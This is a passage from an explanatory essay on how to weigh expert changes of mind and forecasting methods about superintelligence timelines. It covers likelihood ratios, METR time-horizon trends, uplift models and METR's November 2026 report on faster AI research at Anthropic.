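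An enthusiast who endorses 95% of true claims and 60% of false ones has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, so their endorsement raises a 10% probability to 15%. The enthusiast endorses far more of the true claims than the sceptic does, but also endorses so many false ones that their endorsement is weak evidence.

Now suppose the reader hears only that at least one of 20 such sceptics, judging independently, has converted. If the claim is true, this was almost certain to happen. If it is false, each sceptic has a 3% chance of converting by mistake, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. The likelihood ratio falls to about 2.2, and the probability that the claim is true falls to about 20%.

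News of converts usually arrives in this weaker form, because no newspaper reports that a sceptic has read the arguments and remained a sceptic. A reader who could find out about the other nineteen would learn a great deal more. If all twenty studied the claim and exactly one endorsed it, the ratio is:

10 × (0.70/0.97)¹⁹ ≈ 0.02

The claim's probability drops to 0.2%, and it rises above 10% only if at least three of the twenty sceptics convert. But most people who haven't endorsed a claim have never studied it. If each sceptic had only a one-in-ten chance of studying this one, whether or not it was true, one endorsement and nineteen silences would have a likelihood ratio of about 5.9.

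| What the reader learns | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| An enthusiast endorses the claim | 1.6 | 15% |
| A sceptic chosen in advance endorses it | 10 | 53% |
| At least one of 20 sceptics endorses it | 2.2 | 20% |
| Exactly one of 20 does, and all 20 studied it | 0.02 | 0.2% |
| Exactly one of 20 does, and few of them studied it | 5.9 | 40% |

So the same sceptic's change of mind can be strong evidence for or against a claim, depending on what the other sceptics did. Readers can partly guard against misreading it by writing down in advance whose change of mind would impress them.

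The ratio of 10 also assumes that the sceptic can tell good arguments about AI from bad ones. A sceptic without the relevant knowledge might endorse 10% of true claims and 5% of false ones, a ratio of 2, which would raise the reader's credence from 10% to only 18%. If two sceptics with ratios of 10 judge a claim independently, their endorsements should raise the reader's credence to 92%, but if the second simply follows the first, it should stay at 53%. The ratio also applies only to the claim the sceptic endorsed. A sceptic who comes to believe that AI will automate AI research may still doubt that superintelligence will follow, or that it will come soon.

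People are also less willing to endorse a claim when doing so could harm them. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Alexandr Wang made no such sacrifice when he announced in November that superintelligence was arriving, in a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, because he runs AI at a company that is trying to build it. His warning that humans might lose control of it was less clearly in the company's interest. But a sacrifice is evidence of sincerity more than of accuracy, since the Millerites who gave away their possessions were sincere but wrong.

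### Dismissing an argument one has not studied

John Horgan, a science journalist, was one of the Singularity's best-known critics, and in 2010 he called Kurzweil and his followers a cult. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he put Yudkowsky's beliefs in the same class as the geneticist Francis Collins's belief that Jesus rose from the dead. To his credit, he also admitted that an earlier interview with Yudkowsky, in 2008, had gone badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

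Yudkowsky and Kurzweil disagree about a lot. Yudkowsky told Horgan that Moore's law can't be used to predict when AI will arrive, that humans merging with machines is an unlikely route to superintelligence, and that the outcome will not be good by default. He had stopped using the word "Singularity" because it had too many incompatible meanings. So in 2008 Horgan was rejecting Kurzweil's theory, which Yudkowsky didn't hold. Horgan's opinion at that point was some evidence about Kurzweil's forecasts but almost none about an intelligence explosion.

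Horgan had described the Singularity as an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts people from climate change, war and inequality, and he asked Yudkowsky why this was wrong. Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was "trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". He argued that some people will be escapist whether or not machines can improve themselves without limit, so the presence of escapists among the believers is very weak evidence about whether they can. He suggested asking instead what would look different today if self-improvement were going to stall. For instance, if humans could not push machines past the human level, progress in computer chess should have slowed at that level, but it didn't.

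This is a good answer, and it applies equally to believers who explain scepticism as denial or wounded pride. A quick dismissal can still be worth something, because nobody has time to study every strange idea and most of them are false. But a critic who dismisses nearly everything gives very little information by dismissing one more idea. If Horgan rejected 99% of false speculative claims and 90% of true ones, his rejection would lower a claim's probability from 10% to about 9%.

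The computer scientist Scott Aaronson read Kurzweil's book before disputing it in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). He allowed that humans might build superintelligent AI within a century, but thought this less likely than many enthusiasts supposed, and no excuse for neglecting war, poverty and disease. His doubts deserved more weight than Horgan's because he understood the claims he was disputing. In 2022 he took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. That showed that he now thought the subject worth his time, but not that he expected superintelligence in the 2020s.

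### Hinton and Hofstadter

The two most famous changes of mind came in 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4. Geoffrey Hinton left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but now said 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

Hinton easily passes the test of competence, since he helped invent the methods in question. Leaving Google also removed an obvious conflict of interest, though a rich man of 75 gives up less by resigning than a young researcher does. His claim was fairly specific, and he gave a reason that others could examine. Thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and share it all by exchanging numbers, whereas humans must pass on knowledge slowly through speech and writing. This is true, and it is a good reason to think that digital minds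 could eventually outdo biological ones, but it is a much weaker reason to expect that by any particular date, because it was equally true of the small neural networks of the 1990s.

Hinton does not count as a former sceptic about AI, because he had been cautious only about when machines would surpass people overall. He defended neural networks for decades when most of his colleagues had given up on them, and his 2016 forecast that machines would soon replace radiologists was too bold. He has since estimated a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and according to Common Dreams he recently warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. If his change of mind about timing was evidence, the later warnings add less to it, because people who have left a job to warn of a danger seldom stop warning of it.

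Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, comes closer to being a real convert. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, his 1979 book about minds and machines, he guessed that no program would beat every human at chess unless it was generally intelligent. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, proved him wrong in 1997. In 2022 he co-wrote an article in *The Economist* that mocked GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, for answering nonsense questions as if they made sense, such as when the Golden Gate Bridge had been carried across Egypt for the second time. A year later he told a podcast that his core beliefs were collapsing. He had assumed that machines with anything like a human mind were very far off, and now he feared that machines would soon eclipse humanity.

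Hofstadter had no company to promote, and his change of mind plainly made him miserable, so it is hard to suspect his motives. He also knew the arguments well, having written about them for more than forty years. But he was reacting to how fluently the new models used language, and those models would have existed in 2023 whether superintelligence was five years away or fifty. He might well have been just as shaken in either case, so the likelihood ratio for "soon" is close to 1. His distress is better evidence for the more modest claim that language models could do things a thoughtful critic had believed would need a real mind.

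Even Hofstadter never doubted that machines could in principle be intelligent. He argued in his 1979 book that a mind is a kind of pattern, and that a machine could have one.

### November 2026

In November 2026 several well-known people moved their forecasts earlier within a few weeks of each other, after METR reported that AI research at Anthropic was speeding up. Two of them, Paul Christiano and Dwarkesh Patel, then discussed the subject on Patel's podcast.

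Christiano helped to invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, and later became head of safety at the American government's main AI agency. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) contains three of his public lectures and an introduction, under a title that makes him sound like a convert. In the lectures, he put the chance of an AI takeover at about even if companies built AI as fast as they could. On the podcast, he saw a "reasonable chance" of AI much better than humans at almost everything within a year. Patel said Christiano's estimate was a one in three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government.

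But Christiano has worked on the dangers of AI for more than a decade. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016. Christiano used to expect slower progress than Yudkowsky. In 2022 he gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. So his new date is a change of view about timing by someone who leaned towards slower forecasts but never doubted that superintelligence would come.

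Christiano has interests on both sides. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking only for himself, and his advice to slow down would cost OpenAI money. He also leads a research centre that is preparing for the failure of today's safety methods, which is easier to justify if the danger is close. On the whole, his warning looks sincere and well informed. It is also unusually specific, although a one-in-three chance is hard to refute. If no superintelligence has appeared by November 2027, Christiano will have given that outcome a chance of about 67%, and someone who gave superintelligence a 1% chance will have given it 99%, so the result will favour the sceptics only slightly.

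Patel was not a sceptic about AI in general either. Patel (2025) described spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast. They were mediocre at tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and, unlike a human assistant, they didn't get better with practice. He concluded that AGI was further off than he had thought. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025), he gave even odds that AI could do someone's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it could learn on the job as well as a human office worker by 2032. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), he called himself "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term".

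Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). His forecast has changed by several years, which is a real change, but he already expected an intelligence explosion. Anyone who shared his original objection should check whether it still holds. If models have begun to learn on the job, the obstacle he pointed to is disappearing. If Patel instead thinks automated researchers will soon find a way round it, he is relying on the same forecast of faster research as everyone else.

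That dependence is the main reason to discount the November changes as a group. Christiano, Patel and the AI Futures Project all revised their dates at about the same time, after seeing the same report. A layperson who has already raised an estimate because of the report shouldn't raise it again by a similar amount for each expert who did the same. Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that many of these people were catching up with evidence they should have accepted months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress all along. If so, the number of people who changed their minds in November reflects their surprise more than the amount of new evidence.

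On 19 November the military news site Defense One ran an article by John Croxton headlined *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), followed by the news that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as next year. The quotation in the headline is unattributed, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to Christiano or Patel just because they changed their dates that month. It is also unclear what the speaker was wrong about. The speaker could be a lifelong sceptic who was wrong about whether superintelligence is possible, or a believer who was wrong about whether AI research would speed up in 2026 or 2028. A reader learns from the headline only that at least one expert has admitted a serious mistake, which would probably be true in any month.

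### Changes towards doubt

People who moved the other way get fewer headlines. Karthik Tadepalli, who writes a newsletter on AI, first published an explanation of METR's report that largely confirmed its findings. Later that month, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, he wrote that he had grown less and less comfortable with that position (Tadepalli, 2026). The AI Futures Project had used the findings to give a 35 to 65% chance that AI would match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. Tadepalli objected that faster AI research is evidence only that AI research can be automated. People with long timelines mostly dispute the next step, from automated research to superintelligence, which the report didn't cover.

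He probably wasn't following the crowd, since most of the people around him were still moving towards the opposite view when he changed his mind. He found it plausible that tasks with no clear measure of success would hold up superintelligence, but admitted that he hadn't thought about this nearly enough to argue for it. His change of mind is a good reason to infer less from the report, but it is hardly any reason to think that superintelligence is far away.

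Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has both lengthened and shortened his timeline for superintelligence. At the end of 2025 his group forecast it for 2034, and he gave his own date as "around 2030", because progress had been somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* (The Independent, *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*). Less than a year later, the group again saw a substantial chance of it in 2027. A forecaster who sometimes lengthens a timeline is easier to believe when shortening it, because one who only ever shortens it might do so whatever happened. But such large changes within a year are a reason not to treat the group's latest date as settled.

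Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has been surprised in both directions too. In August 2025, he wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the very fast progress he had considered plausible for that year had not happened. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt then expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30% in 2026, but METR's estimate was far higher.

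Ajeya Cotra of METR gives a good example of how to announce a change of mind. In January 2026 she forecast that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. The best model at the time managed about five hours. By early March a new one had reached about twelve, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative, with ten months of the year left. She added that the new measurement was very uncertain and that the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. Her account shows what she believed, what changed and by how much, and most celebrated changes of mind come with less detail.

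Other prominent sceptics have not changed their minds. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for example, denies that intelligence is a single scale and says that any intelligent system can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander replied in October, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, and that later models will at some point pass humans. He also accused Pinker of thinking, at every stage since 2019, that AI was unlikely to get more intelligent than it already was. This is an opponent's summary, but if it is fair, Pinker would probably be a sceptic today whether or not superintelligence was close, so his continued scepticism should hardly affect anyone's estimate of how close it is.

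The novelist and technologist Ramez Naam is a better test. Years ago, in Gizmodo's *is it time to give up on the singularity*, he said he was completely convinced that smarter-than-human machines were possible, but thought them far harder to build than enthusiasts believed. He has since studied the evidence that persuaded others and praised the people who collected it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he still argues that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rely on tidy benchmark tasks, and that figures on how OpenAI and Google staff actually use AI show much slower growth. Because he engages with the argument and identifies his data, his continued doubt deserves roughly as much attention as Patel's change of mind. However, his figures come mostly from OpenAI and Google, while METR's report was about Anthropic, which has not released comparable data.

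## How can evidence for an unprecedented technology be weighed?

Naam disagrees with the forecasters about evidence, so a reader can follow the dispute without first deciding whose judgement to trust. Nobody has ever built a superintelligence, so there are no past cases to show how often it happens. Forecasters try to get round this by splitting the claim into steps, borrowing a frequency from something similar, extending a trend, or modelling how AI research produces better AI. Each method involves choices that can change the answer by years or decades.

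### Multiplying the steps

In 2011 the physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, tried to work out what range of probabilities a reasonable person could hold. He took three events from Vinge's essay: people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years (A), those computers quickly make themselves far more intelligent than humans (B), and this transforms the world beyond recognition (C). As he defined them, B can't happen without A, and C can't happen without B, so:

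P(C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given B)

Nielsen didn't argue for particular values. He asked how low and how high someone could go without claiming knowledge that nobody had. To give human-level AI only a 1% chance in a century, he thought, a person would need a deep insight into how human thought works and why computers can't match it. To give it 99%, a person would need to know that no hidden obstacle lay ahead. (He also cited a 1960 experiment in which people who felt completely certain that they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.)

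| | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI within 100 years | 10–90% | 20–80% |
| Rapid self-improvement, given human-level AI | 10–90% | 20–80% |
| Transformation, given self-improvement | 20–90% | 30–80% |
| All three | 0.2–73% | 1–51% |

So even a sceptic who takes the lowest value in every range should give the Singularity a 1 in 500 chance, and Nielsen concluded that anyone who dismisses it outright needs a careful argument.

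One of his readers objected that the answer depends on the number of steps. Suppose we add a step between B and C, requiring that the new machines take any interest in the physical world, and give both it and the final step a range of 20 to 90%. The bottom of the overall range then falls from 0.2% to 0.04% without any new evidence. Almost any prediction comes out at about one in a thousand if it is split into ten steps with even odds each.

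Nielsen replied that the equation holds however many steps one adds, because a new step only divides up an existing probability. If someone thought transformation had a 50% chance after self-improvement and then split that into two steps, the two probabilities must still multiply to 50%, for instance by being about 71% each. Suppose a sceptic accepts that people will build human-level machines, but adds four conditions for letting them operate freely and gives each one even odds. This implies a 94% chance that the machines will stay confined. Nielsen knew of almost no important technology that anyone had kept confined for long, so he concluded that the four numbers must be too low.

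He was right about the equation but, as his reader saw, wrong about the ranges. "Between 20 and 80%" can't be the reasonable range for every uncertain step, because the final estimate would then depend on how many steps the story was divided into. Nielsen's 1 to 50% is therefore partly a result of his choosing three steps. The method is better at showing where two people disagree than at producing a final figure.

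It can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Another reader pointed out that human-level programs might transform the world without becoming more intelligent, because people could copy them endlessly and run them fast. Suppose the three steps have probabilities of 50%, 50% and 60%, which multiply to 15%. If human-level AI that doesn't improve itself rapidly still has a 20% chance of transforming the world, this second route adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 5%, bringing the total to 20%.

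A third reader worried that this kind of reasoning would give a substantial probability to any claim that nobody can check, such as the claim that there are teacups in the sky. Nielsen answered that one can defend a tiny probability for a teapot orbiting Saturn, because very few spacecraft have gone there and their engineers would have noticed the extra weight. His wide ranges are for people who lack that sort of knowledge.

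### Seventy years without success

Another approach ignores how AI works and counts how long people have failed to build it. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases. If something has failed to happen in *n* trials, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it happens in the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). The chance that it happens at least once in the next *m* trials is:

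*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

AI became a research field in 1956, so by 2026 researchers had gone 70 years without building human-level AI. If each year counts as one trial, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that they build it in the next ten years at 10/81, or about 12%.

The rule looks much less sensible when applied from the start of AI research. In 1956 it would have given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within the first decade. Tom Davidson tried to repair the rule in a 2021 report, *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines*. He replaced the 50% with a much lower starting chance and asked whether each calendar year should count as one trial. A year in which a few dozen people worked on AI surely offered less chance of success than a year in which many thousands did.

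The table shows how much depends on these choices. The growth rates are illustrative round numbers, though a fourfold yearly increase in computing power is at the low end of the range for the largest models since 2010.

| What counts as one trial | Trials so far | Trials in the next ten years | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 70 | 10 | 12% |
| A year, with a starting chance of 1 in 300 | 70 | 10 | 3% |
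| A fixed amount of research, if research doubles every decade | 127 | 128 | 50% |
| A doubling of computing power, at two doublings a year | 70 | 20 | 22% |

In the third row, researchers do as much work in the next decade as in the previous seven combined, so the past failures count for much less. In the fourth row, the largest training run must grow about a millionfold by 2036, which may cost more than anyone can pay. Davidson combined several versions and put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%. He meant this as a starting point for someone who hasn't yet looked at what AI systems can do, and published it before ChatGPT existed.

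The main weakness is that history doesn't determine what to count as a trial or which past cases belong in the reference class. Williams starts from a very broad class. He writes that crazy things rarely happen, and that believers are predicting the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years. A believer could instead choose Szegedy's class, the intellectual tasks at which machines started far behind people and caught up. Superintelligence belongs in both classes, and they suggest opposite conclusions.

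A reference class is still useful for setting the prior odds. A 12% prior is odds of about 1 to 7, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7 would raise it to about even odds. People go wrong when they treat the prior as the final answer, whether to dismiss superintelligence or to declare it inevitable.

### The length of a task

METR's measure of task length, which it calls the time horizon, is the evidence that has moved most forecasts since 2025. Models succeed less often at tasks that take people longer, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to a model's results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. Task length is the time a skilled person takes, so a three-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model itself works for three hours.

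*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of the results at 50% success. GPT-4, from March 2023, managed tasks of about 4 minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, doubling about every 4.7 months.

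Extending the trend is easy. METR's figure for Mythos in May 2026 was 3.1 hours at 80% success. A full-time employee works about 160 hours in a month, so a machine that could reliably do a month's work needs a horizon about 52 times as long, which takes 5.7 doublings:

- at four months per doubling, about 23 months, or April 2028
- at seven months per doubling, about 40 months, or September 2029

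The starting point affects the forecast dates much less than the doubling time does. Naam puts the same model's horizon at about 4 hours, which brings the dates forward by only one and a half to two and a half months. But forecasters disagree about which doubling time to use. In August 2025, Greenblatt estimated it at 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January on a larger set of tasks. Most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error, but the overall trend was faster.

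The doubling time may also change. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, the horizon reaches 160 hours in 18 months instead of 23, and becomes infinite after 40. Two people can therefore see almost the same curve so far and expect very different things in 2029. Mowshowitz makes the general point that small differences in how fast exponential growth accelerates lead to dramatic differences in dates.

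There is also good reason to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 analysis, attributes some of the recent rapid progress to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Companies first used a small share of their computing power for this, then raised the share quickly. A company can raise it from 1% to 50% only once, and after that the computing power used for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's total computing power. The analysis forecast the slowdown for 2026 or 2027, but still suggested a median of about three years to AGI.

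Recent measurements are weak evidence of whether this has happened. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running short of them. According to Cotra, the human times for the longest tasks were also often estimates. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours, which is more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the recent speed. Lee therefore thought in April that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical accident. In November METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

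### What a software task leaves out

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% success is a low standard, since few employers would keep someone who failed half their assignments. Mythos's time horizon is about 16 hours at 50% success but only 3.1 hours at 80%. The objection is a fair warning against treating the 16-hour figure as a measure of reliable work, but a weaker reason to expect progress to stop, because the 80% horizon has been growing at a similar rate. The gap between 3.1 and 16 hours is about 2.4 doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four months, requiring 80% success delays each milestone by less than ten months.

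The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes differences that METR itself listed between its tasks and real work. A program can score every task automatically, the model doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, it seldom has to conserve a scarce resource, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. Witkin also criticises the human times, which come from a small group of METR's peers. His conclusion that the horizon shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers goes too far, because programming is itself knowledge work and a large part of AI research. But the horizon measured on tidy tasks could keep rising while progress on untidy ones stalled.

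METR tested this more directly in its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits what Kirgis and colleagues found when they gave agents whole research questions.

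Companies have also begun to publish how well AI performs on their own work. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would equal about five doublings, and at the fast rate of one doubling every four months, everyone's forecasts would move back by 20 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, in which case the error from extending METR's trend line would increase each year.

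OpenAI's own figures are a little more favourable to the trend than this suggests. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Agents were therefore better at the longer tasks in October than they had been at tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. That at least matches the slower of METR's two rates, although staff may have learned to hand over more suitable tasks. Success also varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

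### Modelling the research itself

A forecaster can extend a trend line without explaining why it rises, but to build a causal model, they have to state what they think drives progress. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when the AI Futures Project's "Automated Coder" will exist. They define it as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

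Their full model is complicated, but they also give a version with only three numbers. "Uplift" is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the authors subtract 1 and assume that the rest doubles at a constant rate:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

In August 2026 Kokotajlo's best guesses were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. With those numbers, uplift would reach the target in 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which is May 2028. The table changes one of these numbers at a time.

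| Assumption changed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift is 4 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift is 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | March 2030 |
| Target uplift is 32 | September 2028 |

All the values for present uplift come from real evidence. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in a survey, while a METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Staff surveys are also doubtful, because people can misjudge how much AI helps them. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 randomised trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

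Lifland and colleagues partly answer this. The uplift that Anthropic's staff reported rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Subtracting 1 gives a rise from 0.25 to 3, which is more than three doublings. Even if staff had exaggerated by the same degree throughout, that would not explain the rise. But their enthusiasm may have grown along with the models' abilities, and nobody has measured that separately.

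The forecasters also disagree with each other. In August, their median dates for an Automated Coder ran from November 2027 to January 2030, and Lifland's 80% range ended in 2070. These forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can. An Automated Coder also isn't a superintelligence, and getting from one to the other depends on whether AI's contribution to research grows faster than research gets harder, a question Good left open.

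An older model shows that the effect of an error on a forecast can depend on the forecast's other assumptions. In 2020 Cotra estimated when developers could afford computing power comparable to the human brain's, and reached a median of about 2050 for the arrival of transformative AI. A thousandfold error in the estimate for the brain would move the date by 20 years if computing power doubled every two years, but by only five if it quadrupled every year. According to Sarma and colleagues, updating such models with newer trends gives dates around 2030, mainly because computing power and the efficiency of AI programs have grown faster than Cotra assumed.

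A causal model has the great advantage of showing critics which assumptions to dispute. Someone who thinks coding is a small part of AI research, or that uplift will level off at 5, can change that number and see how the result changes. The result may look precise, but it is only as reliable as the weakest of these guesses.

### What RAND could and couldn't compare

In their review of AGI forecasting for RAND, an American policy research organisation, Sarma and colleagues don't rank the methods by accuracy. Nobody could yet, because AGI hasn't arrived.

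Each forecasting method tends to fail in a different way. Surveys collect expert knowledge, but their results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Forecasts on websites and prediction markets change quickly after news, but they need an exact definition of AGI, and the narrow definitions that make a bet easy to settle also tend to produce earlier dates. On Metaculus, the median forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Trend extrapolation starts from real measurements but can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Models based on computing power make their assumptions explicit, but small changes to those assumptions can shift the results by decades, and independent researchers haven't systematically checked the influential models.

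The review also rates the robustness of six signals, meaning how consistent and independent they are rather than how accurate. It gives high ratings to growth in computing power, to capital investment and to the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates. It gives a medium rating to the continuation of scaling laws, which describe how models improve regularly with more data and computing power, and low ratings to specific dates and economic forecasts.

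The calculations above make the low rating for specific dates easy to accept, but two of the high ratings seem too generous. Investment is poor independent evidence, since the biggest spenders need bold forecasts to justify the cost. Survey respondents, bettors and modellers may all have moved their dates earlier because they saw the same few AI systems. Awkwardly, language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the review's text. The human researchers checked it and found no consistent slant, but remained alert to blind spots that the models might share.

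### Forecasts worth a reader's time

A reader who can't rebuild these models can still check whether a forecaster has made a claim that could turn out wrong. Such a claim needs a defined event. "Superintelligence has arrived" can mean almost anything, while "80% success on METR's tasks of 160 hours" is fairly precise, provided METR can find enough tasks that long. The Automated Coder falls in between because it is clearly defined, but whether it has been achieved depends on what a company would choose if forced, and it's possible that no company will ever face that choice.

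A forecast that gives a date should also give a probability. Someone who says "AGI by 2030" might mean a 10% chance or a 90% chance, and can later claim to have meant either. Cotra attached probabilities to her forecast of METR's time horizon for the end of 2026, so readers could see by March how much faster progress was than she had expected.

Forecasts about the 2030s are more useful when they come with predictions that can be checked sooner. If METR's 80% horizon keeps doubling every four months from 3.1 hours, it should reach about 25 hours by May 2027. If it doubles every seven months, it should reach about 10 hours by then. A result near either figure would favour the corresponding trend.

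A forecaster should be able to say what evidence would change their mind. Sarma and colleagues suggest two developments that should make people with long timelines reconsider: AI that completes software projects of several weeks by itself, and AI that does more than half of AI research. People with short timelines need similar tests in the other direction. Greenblatt applied one in August 2025, when he explained that the very fast progress he had thought possible might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by then, whereas GPT-5 had reached about three hours.

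## What did the November 2026 evidence of faster AI research show?

On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping to build them. Greenblatt had expected a much smaller gain that year, and the report changed his mind again. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong and calls the report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. On 10 November, the AI Futures Project used the report to forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Getting from METR's measurements to that forecast takes several steps, and each one adds uncertainty.

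### Twice as fast at what?

METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and counts of the code employees wrote. They also interviewed about fifteen key employees. The main measurement they could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

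Overall, METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which are easy to mark.

METR's figure also depends on models that the public hasn't seen. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR says its own figure is higher because it included unreleased models. These three models finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that without them, one could argue that Anthropic's models made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise improved at the old rate.

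The philosopher Toby Ord makes a version of that argument. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. If a company's models normally improve by 10 points a year and one huge run adds another 10, scores rise by 20 points that year. A line drawn through them then looks twice as steep, although the underlying pace hasn't changed. Ord estimates that progress sped up by a factor of about 1.4 after allowing for this.

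METR had repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and with some models left out, and nearly every version still gave about 2. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris also points out that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted. That is a fair defence of METR, but it doesn't help an outsider choose between 1.4 and 2.

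The pace of AI progress has nearly doubled once before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the public index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and links the change to reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. Hardly anyone thinks AI was doing much of the research then. So even if Anthropic's pace has doubled, the doubling alone doesn't show that AI caused it.

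### How METR got to 80%

METR guessed that AI was responsible for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration by October 2026. It reached this figure partly by ruling out other causes. Anthropic's training runs were growing, but no faster than before. A burst of hiring, a large amount of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration in late 2025, but according to Rodriguez they can't explain why it lasted.

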